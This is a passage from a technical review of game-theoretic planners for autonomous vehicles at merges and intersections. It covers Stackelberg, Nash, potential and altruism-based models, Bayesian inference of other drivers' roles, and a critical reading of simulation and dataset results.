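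A leader in this model benefits from the follower's caution but can't influence the follower within the same time step. It has no reason to change its choice, which is already the best response to what the follower does. Li and colleagues found that making the leader the cautious player gives the same equations with the two names swapped. They kept the leader as the bolder player because this matches the usual right of way.

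In the simulator, leaders and followers differ in their payoffs as well as in their caution. Each driver wants to keep a zone around the car clear of other vehicles, and this zone reaches 5 metres ahead of the car's centre for a leader and 14 metres for a follower. The follower's reluctance to enter the intersection therefore comes partly from the maximin rule and partly from the longer zone, and the tests don't show how much each contributes.

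### Roles from the right of way

In the simulator, traffic rules decide who leads in each pair of cars. The program goes through four rules and stops at the first one that gives an answer:

1. If both cars are already in the intersection, the one closer to its exit leads.
2. If at least one of them has not yet entered, the one closer to its entrance leads.
3. If the distances are equal and the cars come from neighbouring roads, the one on the right leads.
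4. If there is still no leader, a car going straight leads one that is turning.

Distances that differ by less than half a metre count as equal, because drivers can't judge them more finely. If no rule applies, as when two cars facing each other both go straight, each treats itself as the follower.

*Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025) uses much the same order of priority without a game, as a simple baseline for planners that maintain beliefs about other drivers. In Li and colleagues' game, a follower may enter while the leader is still crossing if their paths hardly conflict, because the payoffs rather than the rules determine what each car does.

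The rules can contradict one another when there are more than two cars. Suppose four cars arrive together from the south, east, north and west, all going straight. The car from the east is on the right of the car from the south, so it leads that car. By the same rule, the north car leads the east car, the west car leads the north car, and the south car leads the west car. Every car leads one neighbour and follows the other, so the rule doesn't determine which car goes first.

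### From pairs to ten cars

Yoo and Langari handled three drivers by putting them in a fixed order, but no such order exists for the cycle of four cars. A full game also grows too quickly with the number of cars. Each simulated car has four possible accelerations, from hard braking to speeding up, and plans two steps ahead, so it has 16 plans. Ten cars would have about 1.1 trillion combinations of plans.

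Li and colleagues instead let each car play a separate two-player game with every other car and prepare for the least favourable of them. Car $i$ chooses

$$a_i^* = \arg\max_{a_i} \; \min_{j \neq i} \; Q_{ij}(a_i), \qquad Q_{ij}(a_i) = \begin{cases} U_i(a_i, b_j^*) & \text{if } i \text{ leads } j, \\ \min_{a_j} U_i(a_i, a_j) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $b_j^*$ is the maximin action of car $j$ in its game with car $i$. A car in traffic with nine others now has to consider at most nine tables of 256 cells. The prediction can be wrong, because car $j$ is also reacting to the other cars. Li and colleagues think the error is small, since a car that wouldn't go first against one opponent is unlikely to do so against several.

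The model also has a courtesy rule that forbids a car to choose an acceleration that would cause a collision in the next second if the others kept their speed, unless it is already braking as hard as it can. In the four-car cycle, this rule and the followers' caution bring every car to a halt. To end the deadlock, each stopped car edges forward with a probability of 25% in each step, as human drivers sometimes do to find out whether they can go. Once one car has moved, it is closest to its exit or entrance, so it leads the others and crosses first.

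With four cars, exactly one moves in 42% of the steps, but two or more move together in 26%. The courtesy rule doesn't prevent a collision between them, because each car checks its move assuming the others stand still. Li and colleagues found that most of the collisions in their simulations happened this way. Human drivers would use eye contact or a wave to avoid this, but the model leaves out such signals.

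### What the intersection model reproduced

Li and colleagues compared their model with real traffic in only two scenes, one with three cars and one with four, taken from video of an intersection in Canmore, Alberta. They started the simulated cars from the same positions and speeds as the real ones and judged that the model reproduced the scenes with satisfactory accuracy, but they gave no figure for the error. The intersection also has traffic lights, which partly determined the order of crossing that the model is meant to explain.

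The simulated tests were much larger, with 100 runs for each combination of intersection type (three-way, four-way or five-way, with randomly generated layouts) and number of cars, from two to ten. A run succeeded if every car got through within 60 seconds without a collision. No runs failed with two or four cars at three-way or four-way intersections. With up to ten cars, more than 90% of runs at these intersections succeeded. The success rate was 84% at five-way intersections with ten cars. At four-way intersections with six cars, 3% of runs failed, compared with almost half for an earlier model in which cars chose only between stopping and going.

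These results are for slow traffic, because no car could exceed 5 m/s (18 km/h). The 84% success rate also means that about one in six encounters ended in a crash or with a car stuck, which is far more often than with real drivers.

In another test, some cars used a level-k model, which ignores the right of way. A level-0 driver treats the other cars as stationary, a level-1 driver chooses the best response to a level-0 driver, and so on. The adaptive version estimates the other drivers' levels from how they move. In one run, a red car that had the right of way over a blue one waited for a third car to pass. The red car had yielded only to that car, but the blue car's adaptive model classified the red driver as generally timid, so the blue car went ahead of the red one.

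### Working out the role during a merge

Traffic rules help less on a motorway ramp, because drivers in the lane normally have priority but some let others in, and the rules don't identify which ones. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats each lane driver's role as hidden. A driver who intends to let nobody in is a leader, and one who intends to make room is a follower. The paper keeps the same maximin follower and the same leader, who expects the follower to play that way.

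The automated car starts with an even belief, 50% for each role. At every step it predicts where the lane car would be if its driver were a leader and where it would be if its driver were a follower, and compares both predictions with what the lane car did. Write $\sigma$ for the driver's role and $r_\sigma$ for the gap between the observed position and speed and those predicted for that role. The new belief is

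$$P_t(\sigma) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(r_\sigma; 0, W) \, P_{t-1}(\sigma)}{\sum_{\sigma'} \mathcal{N}(r_{\sigma'}; 0, W) \, P_{t-1}(\sigma')},$$

where $\mathcal{N}(r; 0, W)$ is the bell curve with mean zero and spread $W$. This is Bayes' rule, with $W$ standing for how far real drivers stray from the model.

Suppose the lane car's predicted speed after one step is 25 m/s if its driver is a leader and 23 m/s if a follower, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and its observed speed is 23.6 m/s. This observation is 2.2 times as likely for a follower, so the belief that the driver is a follower rises from 50% to 69%. A second such observation raises it to 83%, and a third to 92%. If the predicted speed is the same for both roles, for example because the gap is already large enough, the belief doesn't change, however many observations are made.

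The car then looks through 162 trajectories of its own, which differ in whether and when it starts to change lanes and whether it abandons the change halfway. For each of them it predicts the reply of each lane car under both roles, choosing from 81 speed profiles. Solving the leader-follower model online for every case would take too long, so Liu and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate its solutions. The car picks the trajectory with the highest expected reward, averaged over the roles, that also meets a safety constraint. With $m$ lane cars, this is

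$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} P(\text{no unsafe state with car } k) \; \geq \; m - \varepsilon.$$

The chance of a dangerous outcome with at least one car is never larger than the sum of the chances for each car, so the constraint keeps the total risk below $\varepsilon$, which Liu and colleagues set at 10%. In the example with one lane car, three observations reduce the probability that its driver is a leader to 8%. The merging car may then choose a merge that would be dangerous only if that driver is a leader. If two lane drivers each had an 8% chance of being a leader, and the merge were dangerous with either one, the sum would be 16% and the constraint would forbid the merge.

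The guarantee accounts only for uncertainty about the lane car's role. For each role, the planner predicts a single path for that car and counts the path as either safe or unsafe, even though the belief update allows for drivers who stray from the predicted path. The guarantee also doesn't cover a driver who fits neither role.

A lane driver who plays leader doesn't always keep the merging car out. In the model, only a collision is penalized more heavily than running off the end of the ramp, so the merging car becomes more inclined to move over as the ramp runs out. The leader predicts this and slows down for their own safety.

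### Tests with simulated and recorded drivers

Liu and colleagues first tested the controller against three cars in the target lane that followed the leader-follower model. When all three were leaders, the controlled car slowed after one second and merged behind them. When all three were followers, it sped up and merged in front. When the leaders were ahead of the followers, it merged between the two groups. These runs show that the controller infers the right roles when the drivers really are leaders or followers.

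Next they replaced the lane cars with cars that ran the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car it is following. A yielding driver followed the merging car, and the others followed the car ahead of them. The automated car merged without a collision in the four cases shown. In one case, no driver was yielding, but every lane driver kept a gap of 1.5 seconds. The controller estimated that the second driver was probably a follower, and merged in front of that car. That driver was only keeping a preferred distance. The belief measures how closely a car's motion resembles yielding, and a driver can move that way for other reasons.

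The third test used recordings of morning traffic on US Highway 101, from the same NGSIM collection that Sun and colleagues used. In each of 198 merges, the controller drove the merging car and the other cars followed their recorded paths. It completed 193 merges, or 97.5%, failed to merge in four cases and collided once. In one example, both the controller and the original human driver tried to get in front of a truck, then went in behind it when it didn't yield. Each decision took 0.26 seconds on average on a desktop computer.

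Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded cars couldn't react to the controller. This makes the test harder because no driver would brake for the automated car. But it is also easier because a human driver had completed each of these merges, so the traffic contained at least one usable gap, which the recorded drivers may have opened for that human. The test shows that the controller can recognise a gap in real traffic, but not whether a driver it labels a follower would make room for it.

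Other planners keep the same kind of belief about a driver's destination. In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026), for example, a robot at an intersection yields while it is uncertain which way the other agent is heading.

### Drivers who can be persuaded

Liu and colleagues assumed that a driver's role stays the same throughout the merge, so their car can infer a driver's intention but can't change it. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, the human driver also watches the automated car, forms a belief about its role by the same Bayesian rule, and tends to take the opposite role. If the car looks like a leader, a driver who meant to go first may decide to yield.

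A number $p$ between 0 and 1 describes how willing the driver is to switch. When the driver thinks that the car is a leader, the driver's own role changes according to

$$\begin{pmatrix} P(\text{leader}) \\ P(\text{follower}) \end{pmatrix}_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 - p & 0 \\ p & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} P(\text{leader}) \\ P(\text{follower}) \end{pmatrix}_{\text{old}}.$$

The first column of the matrix describes a driver who was a leader and becomes a follower with probability $p$. The second describes a driver who was a follower and stays one. When the driver thinks the car is a follower, leaders stay leaders and followers become leaders with probability $p$.

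The car uses this rule in a form of MPC that branches. It divides its five-second horizon into two stages. In the first, the driver keeps their present role $\sigma_1$, which the car doesn't know for certain. At the end of that stage, the driver looks at what the car has done and may take a new role $\sigma_2$. Two possible roles in each stage make four possible futures. Writing $u$ for the car's plan, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for its rewards in the two stages, the car solves

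$$\max_{u} \; \sum_{\sigma_1} P(\sigma_1) \Big[ R_1(u, \sigma_1) + \sum_{\sigma_2} P(\sigma_2 \mid \sigma_1, u) \, R_2(u, \sigma_1, \sigma_2) \Big],$$

subject to a limit of 2% on the probability of coming within 7.5 metres of the other vehicle. The car chooses from 11 trajectories, which lead to different target speeds.

The car can persuade the driver because the driver's later role depends on the car's earlier movements, as expressed by the term $P(\sigma_2 \mid \sigma_1, u)$. In Peters and colleagues' contingency game, the car also plans for several possible intentions, but nothing it does makes one of them more likely. In Sadigh and Landolfi's work, a car inched into an intersection to learn about a driver, whereas here it would do so to change the driver's mind. Speeding up in the first stage may take some effort, but it can turn the driver from a leader into a follower in the second.

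At each replanning step, the planner assumes that the driver starts with no opinion about the car's role. A driver who has watched the car hesitate for three seconds will already expect it to yield, but the planner does not account for this.

### Results at a simulated intersection

He and colleagues tested the planner at an intersection. The automated car started 20 metres from the crossing point at 4 m/s, and the human-driven car's starting distance and speed were within 5 metres and 1 m/s of those values. They ran each setting 1,000 times and counted how often each car reached the line first, which gave it the right of way.

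For comparison, both cars first used the plain leader-follower model and started with opposite roles. The driver went first in every run where the driver started as the leader, and the automated car went first in 97.9% of the runs where the driver started as the follower. With the persuasive planner, the results depended on how willing the driver really was to switch roles and how willing the car assumed the driver was.

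| Driver starts as | Real willingness to switch | Willingness the car assumes | Automated car goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| Leader | 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.0% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96.4% |
| Follower | 0.30 | 1.00 | 96.6% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.95 | 38.9% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.2% |

In most runs, the car persuaded a driver who started as a leader to switch to follower, even when the driver was much less willing to switch than the car assumed. No run ended in a collision or broke the safety limit.

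The planner did badly when the car slightly underestimated the driver's willingness to switch from leader to follower. The car went first in 79% of the runs when it assumed a willingness of 0.98, but in none when it assumed 0.95. He and colleagues attribute this drop to the 2% safety limit. If the car is sure that the driver is a leader, the chance that the driver stays one is 2% at a willingness of 0.98, which is just acceptable, and 5% at 0.95, which rules out every plan that depends on the driver giving way. At 0.70, the car gave way to nearly every driver who started as a follower, although it had gone first against almost all of them under the plain model with the car as leader. An engineer would have to know a driver's willingness to switch to within a few percentage points, and nobody has measured it.

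These figures also don't measure how the other driver fared. A driver who brakes early and gently counts the same as one who brakes hard at the last moment, as long as the automated car reaches the line first.

### Leadership without fixed behaviour for each role

Khan and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions*, also infer a role from motion, but in the original Stackelberg sense, where the leader is the agent whose choices the other responds to. The leader needn't be in front or behave aggressively. A driver who is being tailgated may speed up or move over out of caution, which would make the tailgater the leader. But the driver ahead may instead slow down, relying on the tailgater not to risk a crash, and then the driver ahead is the leader.

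The Stackelberg Leadership Filter keeps a large set of particles, each containing an estimate of the two cars' positions and speeds and a guess at which car is leading. At every time step, each particle's guessed leader switches with a small fixed probability. The filter then solves a feedback Stackelberg game for each particle, using its guessed leader, to predict where the cars should be. It discards particles whose predictions fit the new measurement badly and copies those that fit well. The estimated probability that a car is leading is the share of the remaining particles in which it is the guessed leader.

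In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre on a two-way road, the filter identified the front car as leader while the second car drove behind it. As the second car pulled out to pass, the probability of being leader shifted to that car. The results in the driving scenarios matched what one would expect from the right of way, but this is only a check against intuition, since nobody can directly observe who is leading. The filter also identified the correct leader in simulated games where Khan and Fridovich-Keil had set the leader themselves, which is stronger evidence.

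The filter requires both drivers' objectives in advance and direct observations of their controls. A car can estimate another car's acceleration, but the other driver's objective is much harder to determine. An error in the assumed objective could look like a change of leader, because the filter can account for unexpected motion only by changing its estimate of who leads. The method also takes a lot of computation. The solver needed about 1,100 iterations on average in 100 test games about a shepherd and a sheep, and the filter needs a solution for every particle at every step. The maximin model leaves out the leader's influence within a step and takes much less computation to solve.

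### What nobody has tried with real people

No person has yet reacted to any of these controllers. The Canmore and Highway 101 drivers were recorded, and the driver that the persuasive planner persuaded was a copy of the planner's own model. He and colleagues leave human-in-the-loop tests to future work. We therefore don't know whether drivers who intend to yield behave like someone preparing for the worst case, or whether they keep that intention long enough for a car to detect it. We also don't know whether drivers would yield to a car that speeds up toward them or speed up too.

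The nearest evidence comes from a driving-simulator study, *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026), which compared how people drove near an automated car that yielded, one that didn't, and one that responded to them. People's accelerations differed significantly between the three. This supports the idea that a car's behaviour changes what drivers do, which persuasion requires. However, Broaddus and colleagues modelled the drivers with a linear rule that computes acceleration from both cars' positions and speeds. This rule has no leader or follower roles, so it can't represent a driver switching between them.

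*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports that a model called Sequential Chicken can explain how people behaved towards a physical vehicle in a controlled experiment. In this model, the pedestrian and the vehicle approach each other step by step, and at each step both decide at the same time whether to slow down, so neither leads.

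## The view that drivers decide at the same time and nobody leads

Engineers who use Nash games do not assign a leader or a follower. Two drivers approaching a merge are both moving and adjusting to each other, and neither has agreed to follow. Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023), in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control*, add that most Stackelberg planners make the automated car the leader without a clear reason, and that a car's role may be hard to determine in practice.

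In simultaneous play, each driver chooses without having seen the other's choice, even if they act at different times. The reaction delay that led Li and colleagues to use a maximin follower is therefore also an argument for a Nash game.

Another complaint, from *Adaptive Evolutionary Framework for Safe, Efficient, and Cooperative Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (2025), is that Stackelberg games make large errors when the car misjudges other drivers' styles. This is a weaker argument for Nash, because a Nash planner also needs the other driver's cost function to compute that driver's equilibrium strategy.

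### One function for the whole game

A Nash game may have no equilibrium in definite actions. Suppose one driver wants to be in the same lane as the car behind to block it, and the driver behind wants to be in a different lane. Whatever lanes they choose, one of them would rather switch, so a program that updates each driver's best response in turn never stops.

Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, rule this out by designing the costs so that the drivers play a potential game. In a potential game, a single function $F$ of everyone's actions matches each player's incentives. If one player changes their action and the others don't, that player's cost changes by exactly as much as $F$ does:

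$$J_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - J_i(a_i', a_{-i}) = F(a_i, a_{-i}) - F(a_i', a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions. At the combination where $F$ is lowest, no player can lower $F$ alone, so no player can lower their own cost alone. That combination is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and with a finite list of actions there is always one.

Liu and colleagues prove that a game has this property if every driver's cost has the form

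$$J_i = \alpha J_i^{\text{self}}(a_i) + \beta \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}(a_i, a_j), \qquad J_{ij} = J_{ji}.$$

The first term covers what depends on the driver alone, such as speed and comfort. The second covers interactions in pairs, such as a collision penalty, and each pair's penalty must be the same for both drivers. The potential is then

$$F = \alpha \sum_i J_i^{\text{self}} + \beta \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}.$$

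The earlier example in which a car and a driver each choose how hard to push has this form. Its potential is $(u_L - 2)^2 + (u_F - 2)^2 + (u_L + u_F - 2)^2$, which is lowest when both choose 4/3, the Nash equilibrium. The sum of the two costs includes the shared term $(u_L + u_F - 2)^2$ twice instead of once, so it is lowest when both choose 1.2. A planner that minimises the potential finds the equilibrium that two self-interested drivers would reach, and in this example both have a higher cost there than at the best joint choice.

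Drivers who put different weights on safety can still fit the template, because dividing all of a driver's costs by their safety weight doesn't change their choices. A driver who cares about the gap ahead but not the gap behind doesn't fit, because the same gap then adds to the costs of the driver behind but not to those of the driver in front.

The potential also simplifies the computation, because a planner can minimize one function or let each car in turn switch to its best response. Every switch lowers $F$, so the switching must end after finitely many steps. For ten cars with 16 plans each, one round of best responses examines 160 options, while an exhaustive search examines about 1.1 trillion combinations. *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (2026) uses the same form of cost function and spreads the solver's iterations over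 time to reduce the computation further.

However, the equilibrium that best responses reach may not have the lowest value of $F$. The merge game is also a potential game, and since its numbers are payoffs, the highest potential is best. The potential is 0 at both equilibria (merge/yield and wait/hold speed), −3 for wait/yield and −11 for merge/hold speed. If the search starts at wait/yield, whichever car the program updates first goes first, so an arbitrary choice in the code has the same effect as naming a leader in a Stackelberg game.

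Liu and colleagues found that their planners ran fast enough for real-time use in simulated intersections and lane changes. When surrounding vehicles drove without regard for safety, the planners were also more robust than reinforcement learning and than control barrier functions, which restrict a car to actions that keep it in a safe set of states.

### Choosing a gap

Zhang, Han and Grammatico use a Nash game to choose a gap and a separate planner to drive into it. The game's actions are semantic, meaning they describe driving decisions instead of steering angles and accelerations. The car picks a gap and decides, once a second over a five-second horizon, whether to keep its lane, change lanes or probe. To probe, it drives along a line between the two lanes and watches how other drivers react.

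The second player is the surrounding traffic as a group, which can assert itself or yield. Only the driver affected by the chosen gap makes this choice, and the others follow the car ahead of them. This keeps the payoff table small, and the autonomous car can consider different gaps with different opponents.

The program then simulates every pair of actions. The affected driver brakes according to a perceived distance,

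$$d = |\Delta x| \, \beta^{\,2|\Delta y|/w},$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances to the merging car along and across the road, $w$ is the lane width and $\beta$ here measures reluctance to yield. If $\beta$ is 3, a car 10 metres ahead in the next lane seems 90 metres away, and 30 metres away once it straddles the line, so the driver does little until late. If $\beta$ is 1, the driver treats it as already in the lane.

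The car also uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about whether the driver is yielding. It multiplies the group's cost for each action by one minus the probability of that action. If yielding has a probability of 90%, the car multiplies the cost of yielding by 0.1 and the cost of asserting by 0.9. This weighting is a heuristic and differs from the expected cost that Liu, Li and their colleagues computed over the roles in their forced-merge controller.

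When the table has several Nash equilibria, the car picks the one with the lowest social cost, which is its own cost plus the group's. When the table has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, the car uses a Stackelberg equilibrium with itself as the follower.

The other driver may still be playing a different equilibrium, so the motion planner prepares a trajectory tree with one branch per equilibrium and a shared beginning that must be safe under all of them. This resembles Peters and colleagues' contingency game, except that the upper layer has already fixed the other cars' trajectories, so the motion planner does not model how they would respond.

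### Leaving most of the traffic out

Treating all the traffic as one player suits a merge, where a driver mostly deals with one neighbour at a time. At an intersection, a driver may have to deal with several road users at once. If each of $N$ road users can go or yield, the game has $2^N$ outcomes. The 2025 hierarchical game by Liu and colleagues reduces this number in two steps.

First, the car finds the road users whose paths cross its own, then those whose paths cross theirs, and so on. It groups people moving in parallel and represents each group by the one most likely to reach the conflict point at the same time as the car. It then includes as many of these levels as its processor can handle. In one example with 26 road users, this reduced the game to four players and the number of outcomes from about 67 million to 16.

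Second, the car splits the remaining game where it can. If two of its neighbours are not connected through anyone else, it plays a separate game for each and takes the most cautious answer. In one six-player example, this gives two three-player games and one two-player game, which reduces the number of outcomes from 64 to 20. If two neighbours both depend on the same third vehicle, they have to stay in one game, and the total is 24 outcomes.

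Including the second level of neighbours can change the decision. Suppose a car arrives at an intersection after another vehicle, which is waiting for a pedestrian to cross. If the car plays a separate game with each of them, it yields to the vehicle because the vehicle came first. In the three-player game it goes, because it expects the vehicle to keep waiting. That prediction is wrong if the pedestrian stops and waves the vehicle on, which is one reason the design replays the game every few milliseconds and checks each decision for safety before carrying it out.

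In simulations with nine or ten vehicles, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues also prove that leaving out distant road users doesn't make the car unsafe, but the proof assumes that the payoffs already make the Nash decision safe. In another test, the payoffs rewarded only obeying the first-come, first-served rule, and the car hit a vehicle that ignored the rule. The car stopped in time when the payoffs also included the time to a possible collision.

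### Nash against Stackelberg in tests

Bateman and co-authors compared the two games in *Nash or Stackelberg?* (2024), measuring safety, travel efficiency and computing time at simulated intersections. According to Kataria and colleagues' summary, Nash games with all the players together may be more robust than games played in pairs when traffic rules are broken, but they take more computation as the number of players grows. That finding is about how many players to include, so it doesn't rank Nash above Stackelberg. *Nash, Stackelberg and hybrid games*, a master's thesis from the University of Missouri, has the same set-up, with pairwise and multi-player versions of each game, and also combines a Stackelberg game with a potential game.

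Zhang, Han and Grammatico tested several planners on the same 100 motorway merges from INTERACTION, a dataset of recorded traffic. Each test lasted four seconds. The surrounding cars either replayed their recorded paths or reacted according to the intelligent driver model.

| Planner | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, reacting traffic | Distance left to the target lane, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
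| Nash game with trajectory tree | 0 | 0 | 1.21 m |
| Nash game with ordinary MPC | 0 | 0 | 1.20 m |
| Stackelberg game with ordinary MPC | 1 | 0 | 1.13 m |
| Assumes that others yield | 1 | 0 | 1.13 m |
| Potential game over sampled trajectories | 6 | 2 | 0.78 m |
| Nash equilibrium over continuous trajectories | 5 | 1 | 0.92 m |

One crash in 100 runs is too few to show that the Nash game is safer than the Stackelberg game. The two planners with the most crashes also compute Nash equilibria, so the choice of equilibrium matters less here than the rest of the design. Those two planners also got closest to the target lane, which suggests they took more risk to make progress. Zhang, Han and Grammatico say the Stackelberg and potential-game planners crashed because they tend to expect cooperation. The Stackelberg planner's results are almost the same as those of the planner that assumes everyone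 yields, which makes sense if a leader usually predicts that the follower will give way.

The main evidence for the trajectory tree is one selected scenario, in which another driver slowed for a second and then sped up. The planner that assumed the other driver would yield crashed. Both Nash planners abandoned the lane change, but the one with the tree came no closer than 4.1 seconds to a collision, compared with 2.5 seconds for the one without it.

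### Several equilibria, or a stand-off

Defenders of Stackelberg games object that a simultaneous game often doesn't determine which driver goes first. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), many driving interactions have several Nash equilibria, and the Stackelberg game is a natural model for a car planning among drivers who react to it. If the drivers in a simultaneous game act on different equilibria, both may go or both may yield.

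In Li and colleagues' six-car runs, a simultaneous game in which each car chose to stop or go failed almost half the time, and its cars often ended up in deadlock. Their own model had leaders, but it also let cars choose from more accelerations and had a rule for breaking deadlocks, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from having leaders.

The usual reply is to add a rule for choosing among equilibria. One rule selects the equilibrium with the lowest social cost. Another selects a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning that no other outcome would make one driver better off without making the other worse off. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that earlier merging planners have used the second rule. Neither rule can separate merge/yield from wait/hold speed in the merge game, because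 both outcomes have a total payoff of 4 and both are Pareto-optimal.

On a road, the cars' positions and speeds usually break such ties. Kataria and colleagues' two Nash cars both yielded when they started from a standstill, but a difference in speed settled the order. Near-ties are still a problem because each car estimates the other's costs, and a small error can reverse the answer. The hierarchical game deals with this by writing the traffic rule into the payoffs. Yielding is worth 0.5, while going is worth 1 to a car that arrived before all its direct neighbours and 0 to any other car. This works when both drivers know the rule and agree on who came first.

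Evolutionary games model how drivers adjust towards an equilibrium instead of assuming they have already reached one. According to the 2025 evolutionary framework, the speed of adjustment is hard to set because a fixed rate can change a car's behaviour when the situation is stable.

The stronger reply is that naming a leader doesn't remove the ambiguity. The merge game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria. Making the automated car the leader selects the one that favours it, but the other driver still has to select the same one.

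### Carmakers and field tests

Ford helped fund both the 2022 potential-game planners and the hierarchical game, and its engineers co-wrote both papers, but the tests were simulations. As an example of the usual predict-then-plan pipeline, Zhang, Han and Grammatico cite a motion planner that Baidu published in 2018. Baidu runs driverless taxis, but that design is too old to show how they make decisions now.

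In *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed-Traffic*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) field-tested a potential game with automated and human-driven vehicles. Their condition is looser than that of an exact potential game, because a change that benefits one driver must raise the shared function but need not raise it by the same amount. They weight each vehicle by its Shapley value, which measures how much it contributes to the group's result, and they revise their estimate of a human driver's preferences whenever that driver does something the game didn't predict. In simulation, updating both the weights and the preference estimates raised the rate of successful cooperation.

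Fang and colleagues say that the design serves both individual drivers and the whole system. In the pushing example, though, the minimum of the potential left both parties worse off than they could have been, so the claim depends on what counts as good for the system. They also assume in their tests that every vehicle near the bottleneck, including those with human drivers, transmits its exact position and speed. In ordinary traffic, an automated car has to estimate other vehicles' positions and speeds with its own sensors.

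## Who leads: conflicting roles and ways to assign them

A Stackelberg game specifies who leads, but drivers on a road must each work that out for themselves and can reach different answers. He and colleagues allow for this in their model by letting both drivers be leaders or both be followers. In the merge game, two cars that both believe they lead will both go, each expecting the other to make room, while two that both believe they follow will both hold back.

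| | Lane car believes it follows | Lane car believes it leads |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging car believes it leads** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Merging car believes it follows** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

These payoffs are the same as in the original merge table, with roles in place of actions, so choosing a role is the same problem as choosing whether to go.

Because a crash is so much worse than a lost turn, a car should be fairly sure of its role before it leads. Let $q$ be the probability that the lane driver also believes they lead. The merging car's expected payoff is $3(1-q) - 10q$ if it merges. If it waits, its payoff is 1, because the lane driver, whether leading or following, holds their speed when they see the car wait. Merging is therefore better only if $q$ is below 2/13, or about 15%.

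*Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (Geary and Gouk, 2020) defines a conflict as a case in which the players compute different Stackelberg equilibria because they are unsure who leads. In its example, a car comes up behind a stopped vehicle and wants to move into the next lane, where a second car would rather keep its speed. Each car gets a reward of 1 if it does what it prefers and 0 if it yields. Either car would get its preference as the leader, but if both act as leaders they crash. Geary and Gouk accept that the order is known in some places, such as an intersection where vehicles enter as they arrive, but argue that it usually isn't in a lane merge.

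### Altruism as a tie-breaker

Their remedy is to change the payoffs so that two drivers are less likely to want the same thing. Driver $i$ has an altruism level $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 and acts on

$$r_i^* = (1 - \alpha_i)\, r_i + \alpha_i\, r_{-i},$$

where $r_i$ is the driver's own payoff and $r_{-i}$ the other driver's. A driver with $\alpha_i = 0$ cares only about their own payoff, and one with $\alpha_i = 1$ only about the other's.

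In the merge game, going first is worth $3 - 2\alpha$ on this scale to a driver with altruism level $\alpha$, and going second is worth $1 + 2\alpha$. A driver therefore wants to go first if $\alpha$ is below 1/2. If one driver is below 1/2 and the other above it, they agree on the order. If both are below, both go, and if both are above, each waits for the other.

Geary and Gouk measure this with the Area of Conflict, the share of all possible pairs $(\alpha_1, \alpha_2)$ that leave the two drivers in disagreement. For an ordinary Stackelberg game with payoffs like these the area is 1, because each driver always prefers to lead. With the altruistic payoffs it is

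$$\frac{2AB}{(A+B)^2},$$

where $A$ is how much more the first driver gains by going first than by going second, and $B$ is the same difference for the second driver. In the merge game both are 2, so the area is 0.5. Social value orientation, which the Jilin method used to represent driving style, also gives 0.5. An older formula, in which drivers add a fraction of the other's payoff to the whole of their own, leaves the area at 1 when the stakes are equal, because nobody ever puts the other driver first.

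Geary and Gouk's improved version also takes account of the other driver's altruism. Each driver replaces the other's plain payoff with the other's altruistic payoff, and repeats the substitution until the numbers settle. The first driver then acts on a weighted average of the two plain payoffs,

$$r_1^* = w\, r_1 + (1 - w)\, r_2, \qquad w = \frac{1-\alpha_1}{1-\alpha_1\alpha_2},$$

and the second driver uses the same formula with the two drivers swapped.

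This "augmented altruism" reduces the area to about 0.386. Geary and Gouk then simulated lane changes with five altruism levels for each car and ran each of the 25 combinations 25 times. The cars conflicted in all 25 combinations without altruism, in 13 with the simple rule, and in 9 with the augmented one.

The smaller area is less of an improvement than it seems. In half of the conflicts under the simple rule, both drivers wait and lose only time. Under the augmented rule, the drivers can't both prefer going second, so in every remaining conflict both want to go first. Two drivers with altruism levels of 0.8 would both wait under the simple rule and both go under the augmented one. If the levels are random, both cars go in 25% of merges under the simple rule and in 39% under the augmented rule. If a crash has a payoff of −10, the average payoff per car falls from −1.5 to about −2.6. Geary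 and Gouk's simulations don't show this drawback because their planners also had to satisfy a collision-avoidance constraint, so a conflict mainly delayed the cars.

Two cars that run the same software, with the same altruism level and the same stakes, also conflict under either rule. Unequal stakes help the cars agree. Suppose the merging car is near the end of its ramp and gains 3 by going first, while the lane car gains only 1. Under the simple rule, the merging car wants to go first if its altruism level is below 0.75, and the lane car if its level is below 0.25. Two cars at 0.5 would then agree that the merging car goes first. This works only if both drivers know the stakes, and Geary and Gouk assume that they know the payoffs and each other's altruism levels exactly.

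### Two leaders on one-tenth-scale cars

Kataria and colleagues tested mismatched roles on physical vehicles in 2026. They used the QCar 2, a one-tenth-scale car with a depth camera, a laser scanner, wheel sensors and an onboard computer. Two vehicles drove towards an intersection along fixed straight paths that crossed.

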